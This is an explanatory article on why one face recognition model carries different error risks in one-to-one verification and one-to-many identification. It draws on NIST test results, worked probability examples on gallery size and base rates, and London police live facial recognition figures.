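# Why the same face recognition model carries different risk in one-to-one and one-to-many matching

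## How one model serves both verification and identification

Face recognition software measures how alike the faces in photographs are. An automated border gate uses it to check that a traveller is the person pictured in the passport. A police force uses it to search millions of custody photographs for an unknown face, perhaps from a CCTV still. The two systems can run on the same model, but their mistakes differ in kind and number. A false match at the gate lets an impostor through, while one in the police search points officers to someone who may have nothing to do with the case.

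Biometrics specialists call the passport check verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching. The software compares a face with the single stored photograph of the person someone claims to be. They call the police search identification, or one-to-many (1:N) matching. The software compares a face with N stored photographs, without a claimed identity. The photograph under examination is the probe, and the stored photographs are the gallery. Much of the public evidence on both kinds of matching comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run open tests of face recognition software for more than two decades.

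### From photograph to decision

Verification and identification begin with the same steps. The software finds the face in a photograph, crops and aligns it, and feeds it to a neural network. The network turns the image into a template, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that records what distinguishes this face from others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's study of demographic effects, stresses that the network has no built-in representation of any particular person. Developers train it on photographs labelled by identity, and it then extracts identity-related features from faces that were usually absent from the training set. An agency can therefore add a new person to a gallery with one photograph, without retraining the network.

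Templates differ considerably between developers. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, the companion study of one-to-many search, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found proprietary formats ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, and saw no prospect of a standard template. An agency that changes supplier must therefore make new templates from the original photographs.

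A comparison function then takes two templates and produces a single similarity score. Vendors keep their functions secret, but published research often uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. As a simplified example, suppose a template held only two numbers. The probe's template is (0.6, 0.8) and a stored photograph's is (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A second stored photograph, with the template (1, 0), scores only 0.6.

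The system declares a match when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the first pair, at 0.96, matches and the second does not. The system's owner, not the model, sets the threshold to carry out a policy, as Grother explained in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk on the state of the technology.

### Positive, negative and investigative searches

Verification unlocks phones, opens security checkpoints and authorises pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs. Someone the software wrongly rejects usually tries again, but a wrong match gives an impostor access.

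A one-to-many search returns a list of candidates, each with a pointer to a gallery entry and a score. What counts as a good result depends on the purpose of the search. In positive identification, people present themselves as members of the gallery. For example, a building may open its door to anyone whose face matches a staff member's, with no need for a name or card. In negative identification, the operator presumes that people are not in the gallery. A casino that checks its customers against a list of banned gamblers expects nearly all of them to be absent from it, so the correct result is usually an empty list. Investigators with a photograph from a crime scene make no assumption either way. They want a list of people worth looking at, so they set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of the closest faces.

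The study of one-to-many search by Grother and colleagues sets out how operators configure the software for each purpose:

| | Positive identification | Negative identification | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Entry to a gym or cruise ship | Detecting a deportee or a duplicate driving licence application | Crime scene photograph, detainee without papers |
| Implied claim | The person is in the gallery | The person is not in the gallery | None |
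| Threshold | High, for security | High, to limit false positives | Zero |
| Usual correct result | One candidate | No candidates | Not fixed: a list for a person to review |
| Human review | Rare | Rare | Always |

The results of one search can be given to an investigator or filtered by a threshold. Grother's talk included a list of eight candidate faces, with a top score of 3.142, a runner-up at 2.998 and the rest at 1.626 or below. An investigator would receive all eight. In what Grother calls "lights out" identification, a system with a threshold of 3.0 would return only the top face and treat it as the answer, excluding the runner-up for scoring 0.002 too low.

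Good models are now very good at finding one person in a large gallery. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches using photographs taken years later, including a full profile from 2014, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Searches using some very poor images still failed, and one did not return the portrait in the first fifty results.

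### Four error rates

A face recognition system can miss a genuine match or declare a false one, and each error has a one-to-one and a one-to-many version. In a hypothetical example, a firm with fifty staff tests a system for its front door and keeps the threshold at 3.0 throughout.

The firm first tests single comparisons. It collects 1,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person twice, and finds that 20 pairs score below 3.0, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2%. It then collects 10,000 pairs showing two different people, of which 10 score 3.0 or more, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. NIST's slide deck *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* recommends that the two people in each such pair be alike in sex, age and ethnicity. Most random pairs would differ in at least one of these, which would make the test too easy.

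The firm then enrols its fifty staff in the gallery and runs 500 mated searches, which use new photographs of people who are enrolled. In 10 of them, the system fails to return the right person at or above the threshold, so the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is 2%. Finally, the firm runs 1,000 non-mated searches, which use photographs of people who are not enrolled. In 49 of them, the system returns at least one member of staff as a match, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 4.9%.

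The false positive rate rose from one in a thousand to about one in twenty, with the same model and threshold, because each outsider's photograph was compared with fifty people instead of one. According to NIST, identification is harder than verification for this reason. When the person is not in the gallery, the algorithm has to give a low score to all N entries.

FPIR counts searches, so a search that returns three wrong people counts the same as one that returns a single wrong person. It also covers only searches for people who are not in the gallery. If a search for an enrolled person returns both the right face and a stranger's, neither FPIR nor FNIR counts the stranger as an error. Investigative searches use no threshold and always return somebody, so their FPIR is 100%.

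NIST's one-to-one results commonly state the miss rate at an FMR of one in a million, while its one-to-many test, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, fixes the FPIR at three in a thousand. The second rate is three thousand times higher, but the two are not directly comparable, because FMR is measured per comparison and FPIR per search, and a single search may cover millions of faces. Vendors often use the terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate", which properly describe transactions in which a person may make several attempts.

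### What a similarity score means

According to NIST, similarity scores are not probabilities of a match or of a non-match, so a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100, and others from 300 to 10,000. A score has meaning only relative to the distribution of scores that the same algorithm produces.

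A higher score from one face recognition algorithm can be a weaker match than a lower score from another. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken roughly five years apart, through algorithms of different ages. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave them 0.4118, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high on that algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave them a higher score, 0.562, but the match failed because about one in 500 comparisons between different people score that high on it. A Cogent Thales algorithm, also from 2014, gave them 2521, a score that 48% of comparisons between different people reach.

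A threshold is therefore specific to one developer's algorithm, and often to one version of it. A neighbouring police force's threshold is not useful to a force that runs another vendor's software, and an upgrade from the same vendor can change what an existing threshold means.

Even within one algorithm, the score depends on more than identity. NIST (2019) noted that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look like the probe. Grother gave an example in which an image of only 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a photograph of someone else. A low score can come from two different people or from a bad photograph of the same person, which is why Grother and colleagues warn that developers do not build these algorithms to prove that two people are different.

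### The model, the search method and the deployment

People use "the system" to mean the model, the search method or the deployment. The model turns photographs into templates. The search method compares a probe's template with the gallery and decides which candidates to return. The deployment is everything the owner adds: the gallery, the threshold, the cameras, the people who pass in front of them and the staff who review the results.

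Write f for the model, s for the comparison function and T for the threshold. Verification declares a match when

s(f(probe), f(stored photo)) ≥ T.

In its plainest form, identification returns every gallery entry i, from 1 to N, for which

s(f(probe), f(gallery photo i)) ≥ T.

One model serves both tasks in the sense that the function f is the same in both lines. The model also does not adapt to the job. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that vendors almost always ship their algorithms "as is", with no training on the customer's data, so the representation of the face stays fixed until the next software upgrade.

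Real search software often departs from the plain form. Some products use fast-search techniques that skip many of the N comparisons, and some adjust a candidate's score based on the rest of the gallery. These choices affect the errors. NIST (2022) describes one algorithm whose false positives grow with the gallery as the one-to-one error rate predicts, and another whose false positives do not. A vendor may also sell different models for the two tasks. NIST therefore suggests using an algorithm's one-to-one results to understand its search errors only if the developer submitted the same underlying model to both tests.

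Those tests evaluate the model and the search method, but not the deployment. Developers send NIST a compiled "black box", and the agency runs it on large sets of photographs, most of which developers never see. Developers may submit a new version at most once every four months, partly to keep them from tuning their software to the test. Each submission is a prototype that may not match the product on sale, and NIST supplies the gallery and the thresholds. A good result shows what the software can do under NIST's conditions, but its performance with a buyer's own cameras and gallery has to be measured separately.

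In October 2026, NIST began requiring new participants in its one-to-many test to meet a minimum standard of one-to-one accuracy (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026). In 2019 the agency had already asked developers to show high accuracy in verification before it would test them on identification. As the two formulas show, a model that often confuses strangers in single comparisons is a poor basis for a search. But a model can pass the one-to-one standard and still produce many false matches when an operator searches a large gallery with a loose threshold.

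### Recognition and face analysis

Face recognition compares at least two photographs, while face analysis estimates something from a single photograph, such as the person's age, sex or emotional state. A classifier that sorts faces into male and female has those categories built in, whereas a recognition model has no categories for people. NIST used to test both kinds of software under one name, the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but has since split the tests in two. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page the agency keeps updated, FRTE covers recognition and FATE covers analysis, including age estimation and the detection of "morphs", passport photographs that blend two people's faces.

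The distinction matters because much of the argument about bias in face recognition has relied on research into gender classification. Grother and colleagues observed in their demographic study that commentators kept citing two studies in which gender classifiers did badly on black women. Neither study had tested a recognition algorithm. How accurately a program classifies a woman's sex does not establish whether it will match two photographs of her correctly or confuse her with someone else.

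Recognition software may still be biased, but the evidence has to come from recognition tests. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Most of the algorithms had higher error rates for some groups than for others, and the gaps were much larger for false positives than for false negatives.

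## Gallery size: how rare errors become common

In the office door example, a false match rate of 0.1% became a false positive identification rate of 4.9% once the gallery held fifty people. A short formula connects the two rates and gives the expected number of false matches for a gallery of 420 airline passengers or 12 million custody photographs.

### From one comparison to N

Consider a search for someone who is not in the gallery. The software compares the probe with the first stored photograph, and the chance of a false match is the FMR. The chance of a correct result is therefore 1 − FMR. The second comparison has the same chance of ending correctly, and so does every other one. The search returns an empty list only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for any other, these chances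 multiply, and the chance of an empty list is (1 − FMR)ᴺ. The FPIR is the chance of any other outcome:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

For the office door, the chance of no false match in fifty comparisons is 0.999 to the fiftieth power, or 0.951, which leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* calls this the binomial model. It fits most one-to-many algorithms, which make N separate comparisons and sort the scores.

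When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, a simpler version is nearly as good:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

This gives 5% for the office door. The approximation is always too high, because it counts a search that returns two wrong people twice. The error is small for small galleries and grows with gallery size. In a NIST example with 20,000 photographs and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the approximation gives 20% and the full formula gives 18%.

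N × FMR is still the average number of false matches per search when it exceeds 1 and can no longer be a probability. This holds even if the false matches are not independent, because averages add either way. FPIR cannot exceed 100%, but the average number of false matches keeps rising as the gallery grows.

### One model, five galleries

Suppose a model has an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 and an FNMR of 1% at the threshold its owner has chosen. The FMR is realistic, since Apple claims about the same rate for Face ID on its phones, as Grother noted in his 2026 talk. The threshold is the same in every row below, and each search is for a person who is not in the gallery.

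| Gallery | N | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claimed identity | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| Passengers on a flight | 420 | 0.00042 | 0.04% |
| Staff of a large employer | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Travellers in a border database | 1,600,000 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Custody photographs | 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

A stranger who tries to board the flight has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of matching a passenger. At the large employer, the chance of a false match is 1 in 100. With about 693,000 people in the gallery, a search for someone who isn't in it has an even chance of returning at least one wrong face. With 12 million, the operator receives 12 wrong faces on average, and the chance that the search correctly returns none is about 1 in 160,000.

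In a plain search at a fixed threshold, misses, unlike false matches, do not become more common as the gallery grows. The software compares the probe with the right person's photograph once, whatever the gallery's size, so the system misses about 1% of enrolled people at every size in the table. But in a gallery of 12 million photographs, a successful search returns about twelve strangers along with the right person.

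The number of false matches also grows with the number of searches. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against the "Griffin Book", a list of 500 people who have cheated in casinos. With an FMR of 1 in a million, one innocent visitor in 2,000 matches somebody on the list. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino makes five million comparisons and gets five false matches. If 10,000 impostors a day, each with a stolen passport, tried to pass a one-to-one border gate running the same model, the gate would make only 10,000 comparisons and would let one impostor through about every hundred days.

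The usual remedy for a growing gallery is to raise the threshold until the FPIR is back where it was. NIST's one-to-many test holds the FPIR at 0.3%. By the formula, meeting that limit with a gallery of 12 million people requires an FMR of 0.003 ÷ 12,000,000, or one false match in four billion comparisons. At its current threshold, the invented model has an FMR 4,000 times higher and could meet the limit only for galleries of up to about 3,000 people.

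A miss rate measured at an FMR of 1 in a million therefore understates the miss rate in a search of millions, because the search needs a much higher threshold and more genuine matches will fall below it. The formula does not give the number of additional misses, which depends on how well the algorithm separates genuine scores from false ones.

After NIST's 2019 study reported false match rates (FMRs) that varied between demographic groups, one reaction, according to the agency, was "so what?", since rates such as 1 in 10,000 looked too small to matter. That may be a fair response for one-to-one checks. But in a one-to-many search of a gallery of 10,000 people, an FMR of 1 in 10,000 gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 63%.

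### Twins, duplicate records and bad photographs

The formula treats every gallery entry as an equally unlikely match, but relatives are much more likely to match than strangers. According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, compared with 0.3% and 0.9% in East Asia. About 58% of fraternal pairs are of the same sex, which makes them harder to tell apart than a brother and sister. Siblings who are not twins are even more common. Apple warns in its Face ID notice that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

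In verification at a passport gate, a twin can cause a false match only by presenting the other twin's passport. In a search, if one twin's photograph is in the gallery, the software compares it with every probe, including a photograph of the other twin, so a false match can occur without either twin doing anything.

If a gallery of driving licence photographs covers half of the US population, a person who is not in it has about a 0.35% chance (0.7% × 50%) of having an identical twin who is. If the algorithm cannot tell identical twins apart, twins alone take the FPIR past the 0.3% limit, even if the model never confuses two unrelated people. A high enough threshold would suppress these false matches, but twins score so close to genuine pairs that the system would also reject many genuine matches. Twins are enough of a problem that NIST tests one-to-one software on them separately (Hanaoka,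 Ngan and colleagues, 2022, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*). Grother lists twins and siblings among the few cases where a person with good photographs may do better than an algorithm.

Errors in the records have a similar effect. When Grother plotted results for a gallery of 12 million mugshots, some pairs of photos labelled as different people scored as high as genuine matches. Some of these pairs were twins or siblings, and others were one person mistakenly recorded under two identities. When a search matches a person to their other record, it has found the right face, but the test counts a false positive because the names differ.

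Independence also fails because all N comparisons in a search share one probe, and a bad probe can score high against many people at once. Besides the tiny image that scored high against a stranger, Grother's slides show that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera.

The formula can be far off when a few probes produce most of the false matches. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one probe in a hundred is a bad photograph with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and the other ninety-nine never match a stranger. The average FMR is still 1 in a million, so a gallery of 1.6 million produces an average of 1.6 false matches per search. The formula predicts that 80% of searches will return at least one stranger, but only 1% do, and each of those returns about 160. Real searches fall somewhere between this case and the formula's prediction. FPIR does not measure how many strangers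 each search returns.

### Search methods that do not follow the formula

Score normalisation adjusts each score according to how the probe compares with the rest of the gallery. NIST illustrates it with a gallery of 13 people, in which the three highest scores are 9.810, 6.626 and 6.023. Normalisation raises the top score to 10.000, lowers the next two to 5.026 and 4.823, and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 6, the search would return three candidates using the raw scores but only one after normalisation.

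A simplified method shows why this can keep the FPIR flat. Suppose the software reports the gap between the best and second-best scores, and the operator sets the threshold on that gap. In a search for an absent person, a gallery ten times larger contains closer look-alikes, which raise both scores by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changes. If high scores between strangers become exponentially rarer as the score rises, the probability of a gap of any given size does not depend on N. An enrolled person usually still produces a large gap, because the genuine match scores far above the nearest stranger.

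Commercial methods are more elaborate, and some use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. NIST describes algorithms that keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows by stabilising the highest similarity scores between different people.

Under the simplified method, the system still misses more people as the gallery grows. A genuine match scores the same in a large gallery as in a small one, but the nearest stranger scores higher, which narrows the gap between them. A twin in the gallery would narrow the gap further, and so would a second photograph of the same person under another identity. With the second photograph, the system might reject a correct match because it had found that person twice.

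Graph-based search departs from the formula in another way, by skipping most of the comparisons. Before any search, the software links each template to several similar ones to form a network. A search starts at one template, compares the probe with that template's neighbours, and moves to the most similar one. It repeats this until no neighbour is more similar to the probe than the current template. In the design that NIST cites, the search makes long jumps across the gallery in upper layers with few templates, then refines the result in lower layers with more. The number of comparisons grows far more slowly than N.

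A search that makes fewer comparisons can still produce as many false matches, because it looks for the most similar face in the gallery. When the person is absent, that face is the stranger most likely to cause a false match. A graph search that worked perfectly would find the same stranger as a full search and produce the same FPIR. FPIR can fall only if the search misses some look-alikes or the scores are adjusted. NIST lists lower false positive rates, with a question mark, among the possible advantages of these methods, though it also notes that the rates can stay flat as N grows.

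These methods also have practical drawbacks. Building the network can take a lot of computation, and deleting one person from it may not be simple. Scores are also harder to interpret because they may depend on the whole gallery as well as the two photographs. Two agencies with different galleries could therefore get different answers from the same software, threshold and pair of photographs.

A one-to-one FMR does not predict the FPIR of a search for either kind of algorithm, and NIST advises testing the search separately. An operator can find out which kind it has by running the same non-mated probes at the same threshold against two galleries, one ten times larger than the other. If the FPIR is small and rises about tenfold, the formula holds and the operator can extrapolate to larger galleries. If the FPIR barely rises, the formula would greatly overstate the false positives of a large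 gallery.

### Boarding a flight and clearing an airport

NIST measured the effect of gallery size in a simulation of paperless boarding, in which a camera replaces the boarding pass. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, built 567 galleries of 420 people, each representing the passengers on one flight. The gallery photographs came from earlier arrivals in the United States, and the probes were 132,931 photographs from departures in 2018 and early 2019. They then repeated the test with galleries of 42,000, about the number of people who might pass through a central airport checkpoint.

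They set each algorithm's threshold so that only 0.03% of non-mated searches, or 1 in 3,333, would return a match. With the FPIR fixed, any loss of accuracy from a larger gallery had to appear as more misses. By the formula, a gallery of 420 needs an FMR of about 1 in 1.4 million to meet that limit, close to the invented model's rate, while a gallery of 42,000 needs 1 in 140 million. For six of the 29 algorithms, the table shows the share of travellers each one missed, with one stored photograph per person.

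| Algorithm | Submitted | Missed, gallery of 420 | Missed, gallery of 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010 | February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-008 | March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| CloudWalk-HR-000 | February 2021 | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| Canon-CIB-000 | October 2020 | 0.30% | 1.79% |
| NEC-002 | October 2018 | 1.29% | 1.61% |
| Neurotechnology-007 | October 2019 | 2.02% | 31.93% |

Error rates were often about three times higher in the larger galleries, an increase Grother and colleagues consider modest given that those galleries were a hundred times the size. The increase varied widely between algorithms, however. NEC-002 missed only a quarter more travellers in the large galleries, while Neurotechnology-007 missed about sixteen times as many. VisionLabs-010 was the most accurate algorithm for a single flight but third at the checkpoint, where CloudWalk's was best, so a buyer cannot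 assume that the best algorithm for a small gallery is also the best for a large one.

The choice of algorithm mattered more than gallery size. An Idemia algorithm from June 2018 missed 8.13% of travellers in galleries of 420, while the company's March 2021 algorithm missed 0.49% in galleries a hundred times larger.

Storing more photographs of each person also helped. VisionLabs-010 recognised every passenger on 428 of the 567 flights with one stored photograph per person, and on 545 with an average of six. Each extra photograph gives strangers another chance to match, but with the FPIR held at the same limit, the gain in recognising the right person far outweighed this effect.

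The simulation could not replay actual flights because the researchers had no data on the cameras, places or times of the photographs. They also filled each gallery with people whose travel documents came from the same region, and a gallery's make-up affects false matches. The comparison between gallery sizes of 420 and 42,000 is more reliable than any single miss rate because both used the same kinds of photographs.

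### Finding the right face among millions

Gallery size has a much smaller effect when investigators use no threshold. In the 2019 study of one-to-many search, Grother and colleagues ran 154,549 searches against galleries of 640,000 and 12 million people, with all available mugshots of each person. They counted a miss only if the right person was absent from the first fifty candidates. NEC's algorithm missed 0.08% in the smaller gallery and 0.09% in the larger one, and Microsoft's missed 0.04% and 0.06%. A gallery nearly nineteen times larger added at most two misses in 10,000 searches.

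These results fit the formula because the right photograph only has to score higher than nearly all the others to appear among the first fifty, but it needs a high score to pass a strict threshold. Grother and colleagues found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. In those cases a human reviewer has to decide, because an automated system with a high threshold would miss the match, and one with a low threshold would also return strangers.

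Algorithms have improved since then. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the accuracy gaps between vendors in NIST's one-to-many test were narrowing and vendors were competing on how well their software scaled. One of those vendors, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that month that it had achieved top performance in the test.

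Grother said a face recognition search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the probe is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He added caveats for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of the session, described this as accuracy of about 100% "only when everything lines up". An operator can check most of these conditions before a search, but usually not whether the person is in the database.

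## Base rates: what share of matches are wrong

When a search returns a match, the operator wants to know how likely it is to be right. This requires knowing the share of matches that come from people outside the gallery, which depends on both the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the base rate. The FPIR is the share of people outside the gallery who trigger a match. The base rate in identification is the share of people searched who are in the gallery, and in verification it is the share of people checked who are impostors.

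### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, connects the two figures. For a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist, it reads:

P(listed | alert) = P(alert | listed) × P(listed) ÷ [P(alert | listed) × P(listed) + P(alert | unlisted) × P(unlisted)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that someone is on the watchlist, given that the system raised an alert. P(listed) is the base rate. P(alert | listed) is the share of listed people the system catches, or 1 − FNIR, and P(alert | unlisted) is the FPIR. The rule divides the true alerts by all the alerts.

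A shorter version uses odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (1 − FNIR) ÷ FPIR

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly an alert counts in favour of the person being on the list, whatever the base rate.

The invented model has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000,000 and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. In one deployment, it checks a million travellers at a passport gate, 100 of them impostors. In the other, it compares a million passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, 100 of whom walk past the camera.

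| | Passport gate (1:1) | Watchlist camera (1:N) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine matches found | 989,901 travellers admitted | 99 listed people flagged |
| Genuine matches missed | 9,999 travellers refused | 1 listed person missed |
| False matches | 0.0001 impostors admitted | About 9,950 unlisted people flagged |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 99% |

The gate would admit about one impostor for every 10 billion travellers it processed. Among 1 million passers-by, the camera raises about 10,050 alerts, of which only 99 are correct. Its FPIR is 0.995%, so an unlisted passer-by has less than a 1 in 100 chance of setting off an alert, but there are 999,900 unlisted passers-by and only 100 listed ones. Before an alert, the odds that a given passer-by is listed are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by about 99.5, which raises them to only about 1 to 100.

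In this example, the FPIR is about 1%, and a person who matches has a 1% chance of being on the list. It is easy to misread that FPIR as a 99% chance that the person is on the list. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

The gate's refusals are also mostly wrong. It turns away 9,999 genuine travellers and 100 impostors, so 99% of the people it refuses are genuine. The harm is usually smaller, though, because a refused traveller can try again or show the passport to an officer.

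Shortening the watchlist doesn't by itself make a larger share of alerts correct. With 1,000 names instead of 10,000, false alerts fall to about 1,000. But if the people on the shorter list are no more likely to walk past, only 10 of them will, and the share of correct alerts stays at 1%. For each person on the list, a crowd of a million contains, on average, one stranger who would match that person's photograph, while the listed person has only a 1% chance of being there. To raise the share of correct alerts at a given threshold, the operator has to list people who are more likely to walk past. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people on the original list did, 9% of alerts would be correct.

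### Impostors who choose their victims

The gate's figure of 0.0001 assumes that each impostor carries a random person's passport and tries once. Real impostors can do better than that.

An impostor would at least pick a passport from someone of the same sex, similar age and similar origin. NIST measured one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. Among pairs of Nigerian women over 65, about 1 comparison in 72 produced a false match, some 460 times the nominal rate. If choosing a passport this way raised the invented model's FMR by the same factor, the gate would admit about 0.05 impostors per million travellers instead of 0.0001. That multiplier comes from the worst group shown for that algorithm, so it is probably too high for most impostors who choose anyone from their own group. It may be too low for an impostor who chooses a lookalike.

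An impostor with many stolen passports can turn verification into identification by running a one-to-many search before reaching the airport. Suppose each of the 100 impostors has 10,000 stolen passports and software good enough to find the best match. Each then has a 1% chance that at least one passport will work, so on average one of the 100 gets through. With access to 1.6 million passport photographs, an average of 80 would get through.

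Repeated attempts matter less, because three tries at most triple the chance of a false match, to 3 in a million. The increase is probably smaller, since the same face and passport photograph produce similar scores each time. Retries help genuine travellers more than impostors. If attempts were independent, a second try would cut the number of genuine travellers refused from 9,999 to about 100. The real gain would be smaller, because someone who failed because of an old passport photograph will often fail again.

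In the worst case, all 100 impostors borrow an identical twin's passport and the gate admits every one. Even then, only about 1 admission in 10,000 is wrong, because impostors are so rare. A tiny share of wrong matches therefore does not prove that a gate is secure. The gate's owner should ask what share of impostors it stops, including those who have prepared, because that share does not depend on the base rate.

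### Who bears a false match

NIST compares three uses of face recognition. For each, it considers whether most of the people checked have a photograph on file, and who is harmed when false matches are more common in some demographic groups than in others.

| | Dispensing a prescription | Boarding an aircraft | Watching a stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of matching | 1:1 | 1:N | 1:N |
| People checked | Hundreds a day | Hundreds per flight | Tens of thousands a day |
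| Do they have a genuine match? | Almost always | Almost always | Almost never |
| Result of a missed match | Inconvenience | Staff check papers, or a visa holder's exit goes unrecorded | A wanted person goes undetected |
| Result of a false match | Prescription drug fraud | A stowaway, or a mix-up between passengers | Wrongful enforcement action |
| Who suffers from a higher false match rate in some groups | Some pharmacists | The airline and the immigration database | Bystanders |

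Boarding is a one-to-many search, but its base rate is closer to the pharmacy's than to the stadium's. If a million people came to the boarding gates and 100 of them had no ticket for the flight they tried to board, the invented model, searching galleries of 420 passengers, would let through about 0.04 stowaways on average. That is 420 times as many as at the passport gate, but still close to zero.

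Mix-ups between passengers are more common. Out of a million legitimate travellers, the system misses about 10,000, and each of those has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of matching somebody else on the flight, so about four would board under another passenger's name. NIST also mentions that a traveller could go to the wrong gate, match someone on that flight and end up in the wrong city. The airline may then be fined for carrying them to a country that will not admit them.

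The stadium differs from the other two mainly because almost no one who walks in is on the watchlist. A false match there affects someone who did not claim an identity or present a document, and who may not know that a search took place. At the pharmacy, a false match benefits the person in front of the camera and harms the pharmacist.

The same search can help or harm the person it matches. A casino looking for "high-rollers" might mistakenly offer an ordinary gambler free hospitality, as NIST notes, while one looking for cheats might throw the same gambler out. In the Griffin Book example, 10,000 visitors a day produced five false matches. If one listed cheat comes in each day, about one match in six is right. If one comes each month, about one in 150 is right, and staff may stop taking matches seriously after dealing with 150 innocent customers in a row. NIST expects staff to investigate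 each match, for instance by taking more photographs or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

### The Metropolitan Police's figures

London's Metropolitan Police runs the best-documented example of the stadium case, using live facial recognition cameras that scan people in the street and alert officers when a face matches a watchlist. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025), which presents the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or ten people wrongly flagged out of more than 3 million faces scanned. The report counted 2,077 alerts over 203 deployments, according to *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025).

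The 0.0003% is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces, or about one false alert per 300,000 people. It is close to an FPIR because nearly everyone who walks past is unlisted. Dividing the same ten false alerts by the 2,077 alerts gives 0.5%, or about one alert in 208, which is more than 1,400 times higher. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to a person deciding whether to walk down the street, and the second to an officer who has just received an alert.

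Most or all of a system's alerts can be wrong even when it rarely produces a false one, as a trial by the British Transport Police shows. By June 2026 its cameras at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology.

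| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented watchlist camera | 1,000,000 | 10,050 | 9,950 | 100 | 99% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3,000,000 | 2,077 | 10 | About 300,000 | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | About 330,000 | 100% |

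The rail trial did as well as the Metropolitan Police per face scanned, but its only alert was false, so its error rate per alert was 100%. One alert is too little evidence to rank the two systems, but it shows how the same performance per face can be a success in one place and a failure in another. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests that came directly from the technology. The figures don't show whether listed people stayed away from the stations or walked past unnoticed.

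The Metropolitan Police did far better than the invented camera, partly because its false alerts were about 3,000 times rarer per face. The force's register, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists watchlists of about 16,800 people in January 2026. If the lists were that long throughout the previous year and the software compared each face with every entry, ten false alerts in 3 million faces imply an FMR of roughly 1 in 5 billion. The force uses a stricter threshold than the invented camera, so it misses more people who are on the watchlist.

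Second, the base rate was higher. About one passer-by in 1,450 set off an alert that the Metropolitan Police counted as true, compared with one in 10,000 at the invented camera. The force sends its cameras to crime hotspots, which should raise the base rate. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during Live Facial Recognition pilot*, it also describes its watchlists as "bespoke" and "intelligence-led", and says they are drawn up no more than 24 hours before each deployment. Yet at the first four deployments of 2026, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, the watchlists differed in length by at most 12 names, which suggests that most entries were the same across the city. If only one passer-by in 300,000 were on the list, about half of the alerts would be false even with the force's low error rate.

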